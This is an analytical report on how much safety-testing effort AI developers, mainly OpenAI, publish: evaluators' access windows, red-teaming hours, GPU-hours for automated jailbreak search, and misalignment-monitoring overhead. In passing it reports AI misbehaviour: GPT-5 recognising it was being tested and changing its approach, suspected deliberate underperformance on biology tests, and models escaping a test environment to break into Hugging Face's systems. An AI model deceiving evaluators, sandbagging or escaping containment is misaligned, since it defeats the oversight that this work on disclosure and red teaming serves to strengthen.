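The later testing periods reported in OpenAI's system cards range from days to weeks. METR evaluated GPT-5 for three weeks. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which left two weeks to act on the findings before the release on 23 April. Apollo had three days with Astra. These figures do not show a steady decline, because different organisations ran different tests. They confirm that outside evaluators sometimes have only days, as the newspaper's sources said, but at least one had several weeks after the article appeared. The evaluators' own records of when they gained and lost access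 may differ from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI gives no dates for the UK institute's work on GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

### What an access window leaves out

Readers can learn little about the quality of testers' access from its length. When Apollo tested GPT-5, it could see the model's private reasoning only at a limited rate, so the number of usable tests depended on that limit as well as on the time available. OpenAI gave METR background information about training, including an assurance that nothing had pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR thought this made its conclusions much more certain than those of its earlier pre-release evaluations. Three weeks with that information may have been more useful than a longer period without it, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's statements being correct.

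Testing can also begin before the model exists. OpenAI describes the UK institute's work on GPT-5 as part of a longer collaboration, in which the institute had prototype versions of the safeguards and could see how the monitoring system worked. A count that starts on the day the institute received GPT-5 would leave out that earlier work.

When testing starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. METR was looking for dangers that could arise inside OpenAI, such as a model sabotaging research or someone stealing it. It pointed out that staff were already using GPT-5 by the time METR had access, so the best time to guard against those dangers would have passed. A longer testing period just before public release would not solve this problem. METR instead left a safety margin, so that its conclusions would also cover somewhat more capable models that had not yet been built. The European Union's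 code of practice for AI developers includes minimum testing times, but these help with internal risks only if testing starts early enough.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra partly addresses this concern. Before letting staff use the model widely as a coding agent, OpenAI introduced tests that could block internal use, followed by "an initial period of restricted deployment". It does not give the length of that period, which would in any case be hard to interpret as safety effort. Astra might have done thousands of tasks under close watch in two days, or very few in a month. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet its new controls, so a long period could have included a lot of waiting. To judge how much this period tested the model, a reader would need to know how many tasks Astra carried out and how many hours staff spent reviewing alerts from OpenAI's monitoring.

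### Hours that nobody worked

Some of the most prominent durations in system cards measure how long a model ran, which doesn't show how many hours people worked. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit. The experts supervising it could have spent a few hours on occasional checks, or 58 person-hours if two people watched throughout.

Similarly, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 carrying out "multi-day vulnerability research campaigns" on widely used software. Those days are the model's running time. People supervised and redirected the work, but OpenAI does not say how much time they spent. Benchmarks can produce even larger totals. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, OpenAI gives a model 24 hours for each attempt, and up to 100 in some experiments. One pass through the full set at 24 hours each would take up to 1,800 hours of running time. That is more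 than a third of the human hours reported for GPT-5's red teaming, but it could need very little human work once the test was set up. Running time is better treated as a condition of the test, or converted into computing power if it is to count as safety effort.

Other figures in hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person. They do not measure how long the evaluators spent on testing or how long the model took. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The UK institute built a simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours, and GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts.

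### Whether a short test is a weak test

OpenAI defends shorter testing by saying that automation now does more of the work. This is plausible when the same test is run many times, as with Apollo's 10,000 runs of its data-falsification task. If all of those runs took place within Apollo's three days with Astra, they averaged about 139 an hour around the clock, which a team of people typing prompts could not have matched.

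Automation saves less time when evaluators need to understand what happened in a run. METR used another model to check 789 GPT-5 runs for signs of deliberate underperformance and found no clear evidence of it. But people who read the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes identified the run as a test and changed its approach to suit the test. In one case it correctly named METR and the exact task. At 15 minutes per run, reading all 789 would take one person about five weeks. An evaluator with a few days has to read a small sample, add staff or rely on the automated check.

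Fixing the problems testers find also takes time, and adding testers does not shorten it. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer has to change the safeguards, and someone then has to attack the new version. The two groups that tested GPT-5 for prompt injection reported 47 findings in two weeks, and OpenAI considered ten of them notable. OpenAI deployed some fixes before release and planned further work on the remaining risks. With a longer schedule, it could have made more of the fixes and had them tested before release.

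A test can also be short because a developer reuses earlier work. GPT-5 used the same classifiers as ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, to detect dangerous biology questions and answers. OpenAI states that it therefore did no additional testing of them, and it reprints the earlier results. Developers can also reuse attacks. Microsoft's red team generated strings of text designed to break phi-3-medium, an older model, and tried them on phi-4. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, they did not work. Such checks are quick and worth doing, but they cover only known attacks.

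Reusing earlier test results makes the hours for a single release look low, but it doesn't necessarily make the testing worse. The testing of ChatGPT agent's classifiers also helped protect GPT-5's users. Old results are most reliable for parts that have not changed, and here the classifiers were the same but the model whose answers they judged was new. If GPT-5 phrased dangerous information differently from the earlier product, the classifiers might miss more or less of it. In the reprinted results, the second classifier caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. A few hours of testing with GPT-5's answers could have shown whether that figure still held.

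## Computing power spent on safety

Counts of testers and hours leave out the work that machines do. Programs now generate attacks, models grade the results, and other models monitor the product in use. This work can only be measured in computing power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published at least three such figures, two in GPU-hours and one as a percentage.

### The unit

OpenAI gives its totals in A100e GPU-hours, a unit based on the A100 chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. A thousand A100s running continuously would take 29 days to reach 700,000 GPU-hours.

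A developer that uses newer chips has to convert its hours to A100 equivalents, and can do so in more than one way. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has about 3.2 times the A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but reads from memory only about 1.6 times as fast. Peak speed matters more for training a model, while memory speed often limits how fast the model generates answers. A company that logged 100,000 hours on H100s could therefore report either 320,000 or 160,000 A100e GPU-hours. OpenAI does not explain its conversion alongside its totals. The lack of explanation matters most for comparisons with other companies, since OpenAI probably converts the same way each time.

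### What a developer could count

Evaluations use computing power when the model attempts a task and again when another model grades the attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July with three models, shows results as curves across several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI had to repeat those tests at each level, and a model generally uses more computing power the longer it reasons. Other tests use less computing power. To predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, would break content rules, OpenAI had it rewrite only the last answer in each of a set of past conversations.

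Automated red teaming needs an attacker, a target and usually a judge, and each of these can be a large model. The GPT-5.6 card names three methods. Optimisation-based search changes an attack a little at a time and keeps the changes that bring it closer to working. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker by rewarding its successes, and this training takes computing power in addition to that used for the attacks. Test-time search leaves the attacker unchanged and uses computing power to test and refine more candidate attacks. The attacker's share of the total computing power can vary widely between these methods.

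Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and resist attacks. It can also include training the classifiers that monitor the model. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs. OpenAI has to train them separately for each model, so every release that uses them requires additional computing power.

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as people use the model, and the amount rises with traffic. Most of the other safety computing for a release happens before launch, although OpenAI said it would keep running automated red teaming on GPT-5.6 afterwards. Safety research includes experiments on models that a developer may never release, so the computing power it uses belongs in a company-wide total.

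### 700,000 hours and 200,000 hours

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It cites this figure to support a broader claim that its safeguard testing was "more intensive than for any earlier release", but doesn't compare it with a figure for an earlier release. Eight weeks later, in the Astra card, OpenAI estimated 200,000 A100e GPU-hours for "one measured portion" of its automated red teaming. The second figure is about 71% lower, but because it covers only part of the automated red teaming, it doesn't show that OpenAI reduced its effort for Astra, the more dangerous model.

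| | GPT-5.6 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A100e GPU-hours | Over 700,000 | An estimated 200,000 |
| Work covered | Automated search for universal jailbreaks | One measured portion of automated red teaming |
| Methods included | Optimisation-based search, reinforcement learning and test-time search | Not stated for the measured portion |
| Whose computing counts | Not stated | The tested model's only |
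| Stated exclusions | None | Attacker and helper models |

The larger figure appears to include the attackers' computing, because OpenAI describes it as the total for several search methods, one of which involves training an attacker. But OpenAI does not confirm this, and the same wording would also fit a total that counted only the tested models' computing. OpenAI also does not state how many of the hours went to each of the three models in the family.

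The Astra figure leaves out two amounts: the computing used by attackers and helpers in the measured portion, and all the computing in the rest of the campaign. Suppose the measured portion was a share m of the whole campaign, and the tested model accounted for a share s of the computing throughout. The full total would then be:

total = 200,000 / (m × s)

| Share of the campaign measured | Tested model used 80% | Tested model used 50% | Tested model used 25% |
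|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 25% | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 3,200,000 |

The total passes 700,000 once m × s falls below about 0.29. That would happen if, for example, OpenAI measured half of the campaign and the tested model did half of the computing. OpenAI published neither share, so readers can't tell which cell is correct. If the GPT-5.6 figure also covered only the tested models, that campaign's total would be above 700,000 too. The two disclosures are compatible with a large fall in effort, a large rise, or no change.

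Two GPU-hour totals that include the same kinds of work could still represent different amounts of testing. If Astra needs more computing than GPT-5.6 Sol to write an answer, the same GPU-hours would cover fewer attacks on Astra. Replaying old jailbreaks, as OpenAI did in Astra's regression tests, takes far less computing than finding them did, and any GPU-hours spent on the original search would count toward an earlier release's total.

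OpenAI claims that GPT-Red is more efficient than its earlier attacker, which is another reason not to read the smaller figure as weaker testing. OpenAI could demonstrate this by running both attackers against the same older model and publishing how many GPU-hours each needed to break it. Without such a test, readers can't verify the size of the improvement.

The Astra disclosure has gaps, but it is better than the GPT-5.6 disclosure because OpenAI states what the Astra figure leaves out and calls it a partial accounting. The GPT-5.6 figure is larger but harder to interpret.

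### What the larger search found

The GPT-5.6 card does connect the computing power to a result. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may make hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first round of internal testing and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

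That last figure is for a single known attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards by hand, with detailed feedback on what they blocked, and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to launch. Finding them often took only hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Skilled people could therefore still find jailbreaks quickly after 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search and the fixes that followed. More computing of the same kind might not have prevented this, since people and programs tend to look for different weaknesses.

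GPU-hours also cannot replace the number of trials in the formulas for null results, because one attempt may be a short prompt or an attack with hundreds of tool calls. To convert 700,000 GPU-hours into a number of independent attempts, a reader would need to know how much computing was used per attempt and how many of the attempts were independent.

### From GPU-hours to operations and dollars

Converting the hours into arithmetic operations makes it possible to compare them with the cost of training a model. The A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and an hour has 3,600 seconds:

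200,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 operations

700,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 7.9 × 10^23 operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much computing goes into AI models. As of September 2025, its largest published training estimate was about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The Astra figure is about 0.04% of that estimate, and the GPT-5.6 figure is about 0.16%.

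These percentages only give a sense of scale. Grok 4 is another company's model, so they don't show what share of its own computing power OpenAI spent on safety. They also compare one part of one kind of safety computing with an entire training run, and a model newer than Grok 4 may have taken more computing power to train.

The conversion above assumes that every chip ran at peak speed for every hour, while Epoch AI's estimate is for operations actually carried out. In practice, chips run well below peak speed because they spend time waiting for data. If the red-teaming chips averaged 30% of peak speed, the percentages would fall to about 0.013% and 0.05%. Automated red teaming on this scale takes little computing power compared with training a leading model, even if the true total for Astra was several times the published one.

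Rental prices give a rough cost in dollars. Amazon Web Services long listed its server with eight A100s at $32.77 an hour on demand, or $11.57 an hour on a three-year commitment. That is about $4.10 or $1.45 per chip per hour. At those prices, 200,000 chip-hours would cost between $290,000 and $820,000, and 700,000 between $1.0 million and $2.9 million. The upper estimates are likely too high for 2026, because OpenAI buys computing in far larger quantities and probably pays less, and rents for old chips tend to fall.

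Automated and human red teaming may cost similar amounts. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, the 5,000 hours that outside testers spent on GPT-5 would have cost $750,000, which is within the cost range for the measured portion of Astra's automated red teaming.

### The cost of monitoring

The largest safety cost of a widely used model could be one for which the developer has published no total. OpenAI added monitoring for misalignment when customers use Astra with tools, and described the cost only as "significant". The monitor reads the model's private reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation. It looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data, and can pause or end the conversation.

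OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published two weeks before the Astra card, estimates the overhead of a similar system that OpenAI uses internally at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it in training. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, the monitoring has also applied to all other internal use of Astra with tools.

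The system's activation classifiers check every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The overhead therefore depends on how often the classifiers flag a run. In a hypothetical example, the classifiers add 2% to the computing power used by every run, and an investigation uses three times as much as the run it examines. If 6% of runs lead to an investigation, the overhead is 2% + 3 × 6% = 20%. If only 1% do, it is 5%. The same system can therefore have very different overheads on different work, and OpenAI reports that the overhead varies substantially.

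The 20% is measured against the inference being monitored, but it is easy to mistake for a share of the whole company's resources. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* refers to AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment, although the article explains that the figure is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the figure as 20% on top of the monitored inference. If that inference made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing before monitoring was added, monitoring would increase the company's total by 2%. Even if OpenAI monitored everything else it ran, monitoring would make up 20 parts in 120, or about 17%, of the new total.

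The internal rate of 20% is a reasonable first guess for Astra's customers, because OpenAI modelled the external system on the internal one, but the margin of error is wide. Customers give the model different work, which may set off fewer or more investigations. Coverage also varies by product. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces has no misalignment monitoring, because it does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. In another, the system cannot link some requests into a full record of what the model did.

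Even at a much lower rate, monitoring could soon use more computing power than the published red-teaming figure. Suppose that customers' use of Astra with tools kept the equivalent of 10,000 A100s busy. At 20%, monitoring would occupy another 2,000 and would use 200,000 A100e GPU-hours in just over four days. At 5%, it would take about 17 days to use the same amount. The 10,000 is a guess, since OpenAI does not publish how much computing power Astra's customers use. If the true number is lower, monitoring would take longer to reach that total, but a popular model stays in service for months.

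Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead. The internal monitoring is therefore one of the clearer cases of safety effort under the extra-cost rule, because the company pays for computing it would otherwise not need. The external system is a slightly less clear case, because business customers can have its alerts sent to their own security teams, a feature they might pay for.

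### Computing that a pause leaves unused

The same announcement describes delays that GPU-hours do not measure. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post. It wrote that the stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

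Chips left idle by a safety rule cost the company money but do no safety work, so their hours do not belong in a total for safety computing. Reporting the delay separately, in days, would be more accurate. The chips may not have been idle during OpenAI's pause. The company ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards, and it moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the change as a shift of resources towards safety. Measuring that shift would require figures for the computing used for safety work before and during the pause, and OpenAI's announcement includes neither.

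### The 20% pledge of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to a new team working on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

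The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by then and later had 200,000, the pledge would still cover only 2,000 chips, or 1% of the later total. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips ordered but not yet received.

The four-year period could mean at least two things. OpenAI might have meant to give the team a fifth of those chips for the whole four years, which in this example would be 2,000 chips, or 8,000 chip-years in total. Or it might have meant a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, which would be 500 chips at a time, or 2,000 chip-years in total. Under the second reading, the team would get a quarter as much computing, and OpenAI could also have left most of it until the final year.

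Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept the promise. About six unnamed people familiar with the team told the magazine that the team had never received close to 20%, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI had dissolved the team days earlier, after both team leaders resigned. When Leike left, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account, although he gave no figures.

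After a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the senators that the pledge had always covered the whole company rather than a single team.

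OpenAI said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this reply some support. But it described their task as aligning superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. Counting every safety effort would include the training that teaches ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, the filters on its answers and the tests before each release. Under the purpose rule, a company could reach 20% through this work without running any experiments on superintelligence.

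Neither Altman's statement nor the original pledge included a figure for the computing used. Fortune's account is the stronger evidence about the team, since several people described the same shortage and Leike's public statement agrees with them. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI is meeting the company-wide version of the pledge, whose four years run until July 2027. To check that, an outsider would need to know how much computing OpenAI had secured in July 2023, how much it has since used for safety, and which work it counts as safety.

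### Pledges since then

No developer appears to have made a comparable public promise of computing power since. In a safety roadmap published in July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluations and monitoring may affect productivity, but Xataka found no specific figure in the roadmap like OpenAI's 20%. The 20% is an estimate of running overhead, and OpenAI did not promise to keep the overhead at that level. A more efficient monitor would lower it without weakening the protection.

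Most of the later commitments are of money. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get access to computing power. At the A100 prices above, $7.5 million would rent between 1.8 million and 5.2 million GPU-hours, several times the GPT-5.6 figure. Much of the money will presumably go on salaries, so these figures are upper limits.

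The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company, has promised far more. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "A.I. resilience", and that it then planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026. Resilience includes model safety, protecting young users and preparing for natural epidemics, and the 2026 plan also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. The article does not break down either sum, so it is unknown how much will go to model safety, or how much of that will pay for computing. The foundation's 2024 accounts show that it paid out about $7.6 million that year, including a $950,000 grant to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research.

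## What each developer's latest report states and omits

Four companies released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Google released three versions of Gemini 4 (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers cannot download any of the eight, so outsiders can test them only through the access each company provides. Readers can learn how much testing took place before release only from what the companies and their evaluators publish.

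### Which documents to compare

At the current pace of releases, a comparison of flagship system cards goes out of date in about ten weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 75 days after the GPT-6 Astra card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Fable 5.2 under 9 November, 69 days after Fable 5.1.

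Developers also edit cards after publishing them. OpenAI added the email tests to the Astra card almost four weeks after release, and the GPT-6.2 card has a change log. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement in that card on launch day. A claim that a card omits a figure therefore applies only to the version that was checked.

Many cards cover more than one product, which makes it harder to tell which product an effort figure applies to. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable. Time spent measuring the underlying model's capabilities counts for both products, but time spent attacking the extra safeguards counts only for Fable. OpenAI's newest card covers Astra and Sol together, although OpenAI judged that only Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.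 If the card gave one total for testing hours, readers would need to know how the hours were split before comparing it with the total for GPT-6 Astra.

### The comparison

The table uses four codes. "Number given" means the document has a figure for the measure, even if the figure covers only part of the work. "Mentioned without a number" means the developer refers to the people, time, computing power or money involved but gives no figure. "Absent" means the developer describes the work but leaves the measure out. "Not assessed" means no judgement was made, so the measure may or may not appear in the document.

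The GPT-6.2 row relies on thezvi's account of the card, and the Anthropic row applies to the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card.

| Developer and document | Internal testers | External testers | Person-hours | Access window | Evaluation computing | Monitoring computing | Safety staff | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (17 November) | Not assessed | Number given | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
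| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Mentioned without a number | Mentioned without a number | Absent | Number given | Number given | Mentioned without a number | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Mentioned without a number | Mentioned without a number | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

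Only the Astra row is close to complete, so readers cannot use the table to rank the companies. It does not show whether Google DeepMind or Alibaba publishes more effort figures than OpenAI, or whether the body of Anthropic's card has figures that its summary lacks.

Some of the codes were close calls. OpenAI had four private organisations try to jailbreak Astra, but the table codes this as a mention because the measure is the number of testers, and an organisation might assign one person or fifty. The table does not count the 25 specialists at OpenAI's biosecurity workshop because they did not test Astra. Person-hours are coded "absent" because OpenAI does not say how long the four organisations worked.

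The GPT-6.2 row is coded "number given" for external testers because thezvi reports that "two leading experts" found the new Astra weak at coming up with threats. That is a count of people, so it meets the rule, but it covers only one exercise. The result is slightly perverse, because the older card gets the lower code even though its four organisations probably sent more than two people. "Number given" is best read as a sign that there is a figure to look up.

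A statement counts as being about computing power only if the developer refers to that resource, not just to the activity that uses it. OpenAI wrote that it monitors Astra "with significant compute cost", which refers to computing power but gives no amount. In the GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI writes that "we have expanded our misalignment monitoring", which refers only to the activity. Without a figure for the earlier system, a reader could not tell how large the expansion was.

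In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its determination that the model is still far from being able to replace Anthropic's own researchers. This counts as a mention of outside testers. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names Frontier Design and METR, but introduces them with "including", so it is unclear how many organisations took part.

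### Adjectives and numbers

Developers often describe their effort with an adjective when they could give a figure. OpenAI calls its jailbreak testing of Astra "rigorous". In Goel's paraphrase, Anthropic told the press that it had done "extensive" safety testing of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). Outsiders can't check whether either word is accurate.

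The same companies give exact figures for other things. In the Opus 5.5 announcement, Anthropic reports that the model succeeded 39 out of 40 times when asked to cut the loading times of a web app, and that one customer used it to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. For safety, Anthropic gives a rounded test size, describing its automated behavioural audit as covering "thousands of simulated scenarios". Announcements are meant to report outcomes such as 39 out of 40, so the difference is not a matter of honesty. Still, a customer can judge how well Anthropic supports its claim about web apps, but not its claims about the outside testing.

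Sometimes a single passage includes a figure for part of the work and only a description of the rest. Just before reporting 700,000 GPU-hours of automated work for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that "Expert humans and external testers" used a diverse set of approaches to find gaps, but it gives no figure for their work.

The Opus 5.5 summary also reports a null result for Anthropic's cyber safeguards: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." To interpret this, a reader would need to know how long the search lasted, as with the four organisations that attacked Astra, and what separates a critical jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic also states that it chose a temporarily wider safety margin for these safeguards, which blocks more legitimate requests, but a reader can infer little about the size of the search from that design decision.

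Anthropic refers readers of the Opus 5.5 summary to a Risk Report for the overall risk from misalignment. That report is from August 2026, a month before the model's release. A table that covers only system cards would miss any effort figures in it.

### Common and rare measures

The effort figures that OpenAI's cards from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra give most often are the number of outside testers and the length of their access. Figures for computing power first appear in the summer of 2026. The cards rarely give total hours worked, and the GPT-5 card is the main exception.

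Figures for internal testers are even rarer, and the closest is the list of names in the GPT-4 credits. The reports contain almost no spending figures. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty was the reward for a single success, so it doesn't indicate total spending. Safety staffing and spending also describe a company more than a release, so they fit more naturally in an annual report than in a system card.

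Outsiders' work is better quantified than internal work in people and time, but less well quantified in computing power. OpenAI has published hours or access windows for some outside testers, but no comparable figures for its own red teamers. Its GPU-hour figures describe its own automated red teaming, while outside evaluators usually report how many tasks or runs they completed.

### What an evaluator's own report adds

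For GPT-6.2 Astra, an outside evaluator has published a fuller record of its access than OpenAI normally gives for anyone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has five dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch |
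| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio had 18 days from first access to the final report, but it had the versions intended for launch for only seven of them, as long as its whole test of GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI then had four days to act on the final report. A developer could have truthfully published either 18 days or seven as the access window, but either figure alone would have left out the rest of this timeline.

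The dates are useful because, in the first week, the model failed to refuse nearly all requests in one of SecureBio's tests. The test asks an agent to get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to their orders. OpenAI relies on the model to refuse such requests and on separate classifiers to block them if it does not. SecureBio tested a version with the classifiers switched off to see how the model behaved alone. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this condition, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

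After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request with the classifiers still off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected either way. SecureBio points out that the model's own refusals still matter, because an attacker might get around the classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

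SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings after four days, so it might well have found the fault if it had been given only three days, but it could not have tested the repair. The chance to test repairs is a better argument for longer access than the hope of finding more problems. With GPT-5.5, by contrast, a configuration problem stopped the UK institute from verifying the final safeguards.

The report is also an incomplete record of effort, because SecureBio mentions "virology experts" who questioned the model by hand but does not give their number in its list of methods. SecureBio states that it chose its own methods and reviewed the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. This gives readers some assurance that the developer did not design the test to produce a favorable result.

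More detail about effort would help explain why the evaluators disagreed. According to thezvi, Sequitur Research found large improvements in the model's biological abilities, while SecureBio found a gain of about three percentage points on a test of practical virology but lower scores on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. The two may have measured different skills. One may also have worked harder to get the model's best performance, which takes skilled people and time. thezvi suspects instead that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Figures for hours and staff would show whether a difference in effort was a plausible cause, though they would not settle the question.

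### Whether longer cards disclose more

The Astra card is long enough to test whether a longer document discloses more effort. According to its table of contents, the chapter on biological, cyber and self-improvement risks doesn't start until page 71. About 27 of the earlier pages cover monitorability, meaning how well people or other models can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes while it reasons, and 12 of those are about whether the model can evade a monitor. The section on Apollo's tests and the chapter on how OpenAI handled the model internally each take up no more than one page.

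Most of the length therefore goes to results and to explaining how each test works, which is valuable but adds few effort figures. The GPT-5 card's one line of totals gives better information about human effort than the Astra card's whole account of external red teaming. Microsoft's report on phi-4 has only a short passage on red teaming, with one duration in it.

A developer could fill in all eight columns of the table in one paragraph and explain what each number includes in a second. The length of a card therefore reflects how many tests the company chose to write up, and there is no reason to expect companies with longer cards to disclose more about the work.

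### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies against 100 indicators. Each indicator describes a piece of information and what a company has to publish to earn the point. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, and the rest cover the model itself and its use after release.

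Several indicators come close to covering safety effort. The closest is how the company allocates its computing, which is part of a group of nine indicators on computing power that also covers the hardware and energy used to build the model. If a company answered by listing what each team received, a reader could work out the safety team's share. Other indicators cover the instructions given to people who produce training data, whose work often serves both safety and usefulness. Another covers AI bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults.

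The risk-testing indicators in the first two editions of the index covered whether a company had evaluated its model for harmful behaviour before release and whether outside parties had evaluated it. A company could satisfy both with a day's work or a year's, provided it published what the indicators required. A high score is therefore good evidence that a company documents its models but weak evidence of how hard it tests them. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the score alone does not show whether IBM publishes its testers' hours.

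The index's findings on evaluations fit the pattern in system cards. Wan and colleagues report that companies tend to disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties assess a model before release. Wan and colleagues also found that training computing is among the subjects companies disclose least, so readers can't compare safety figures such as OpenAI's GPU-hours with the total used for training.

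| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

The paper's abstract gives the latest mean as 40, while the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41. On either figure, the mean fell by about 17 points in a year and a half, which does not necessarily mean that companies became much more secretive.

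Part of the fall comes from the choice of companies. The 2025 edition added four that the index had never scored: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without them, the 2025 mean rises from 40.69 across 13 companies to about 49 across the nine that also appeared in 2024, which removes about half of the drop. This correction is rough because the 2024 mean also included five companies that the 2025 edition did not score.

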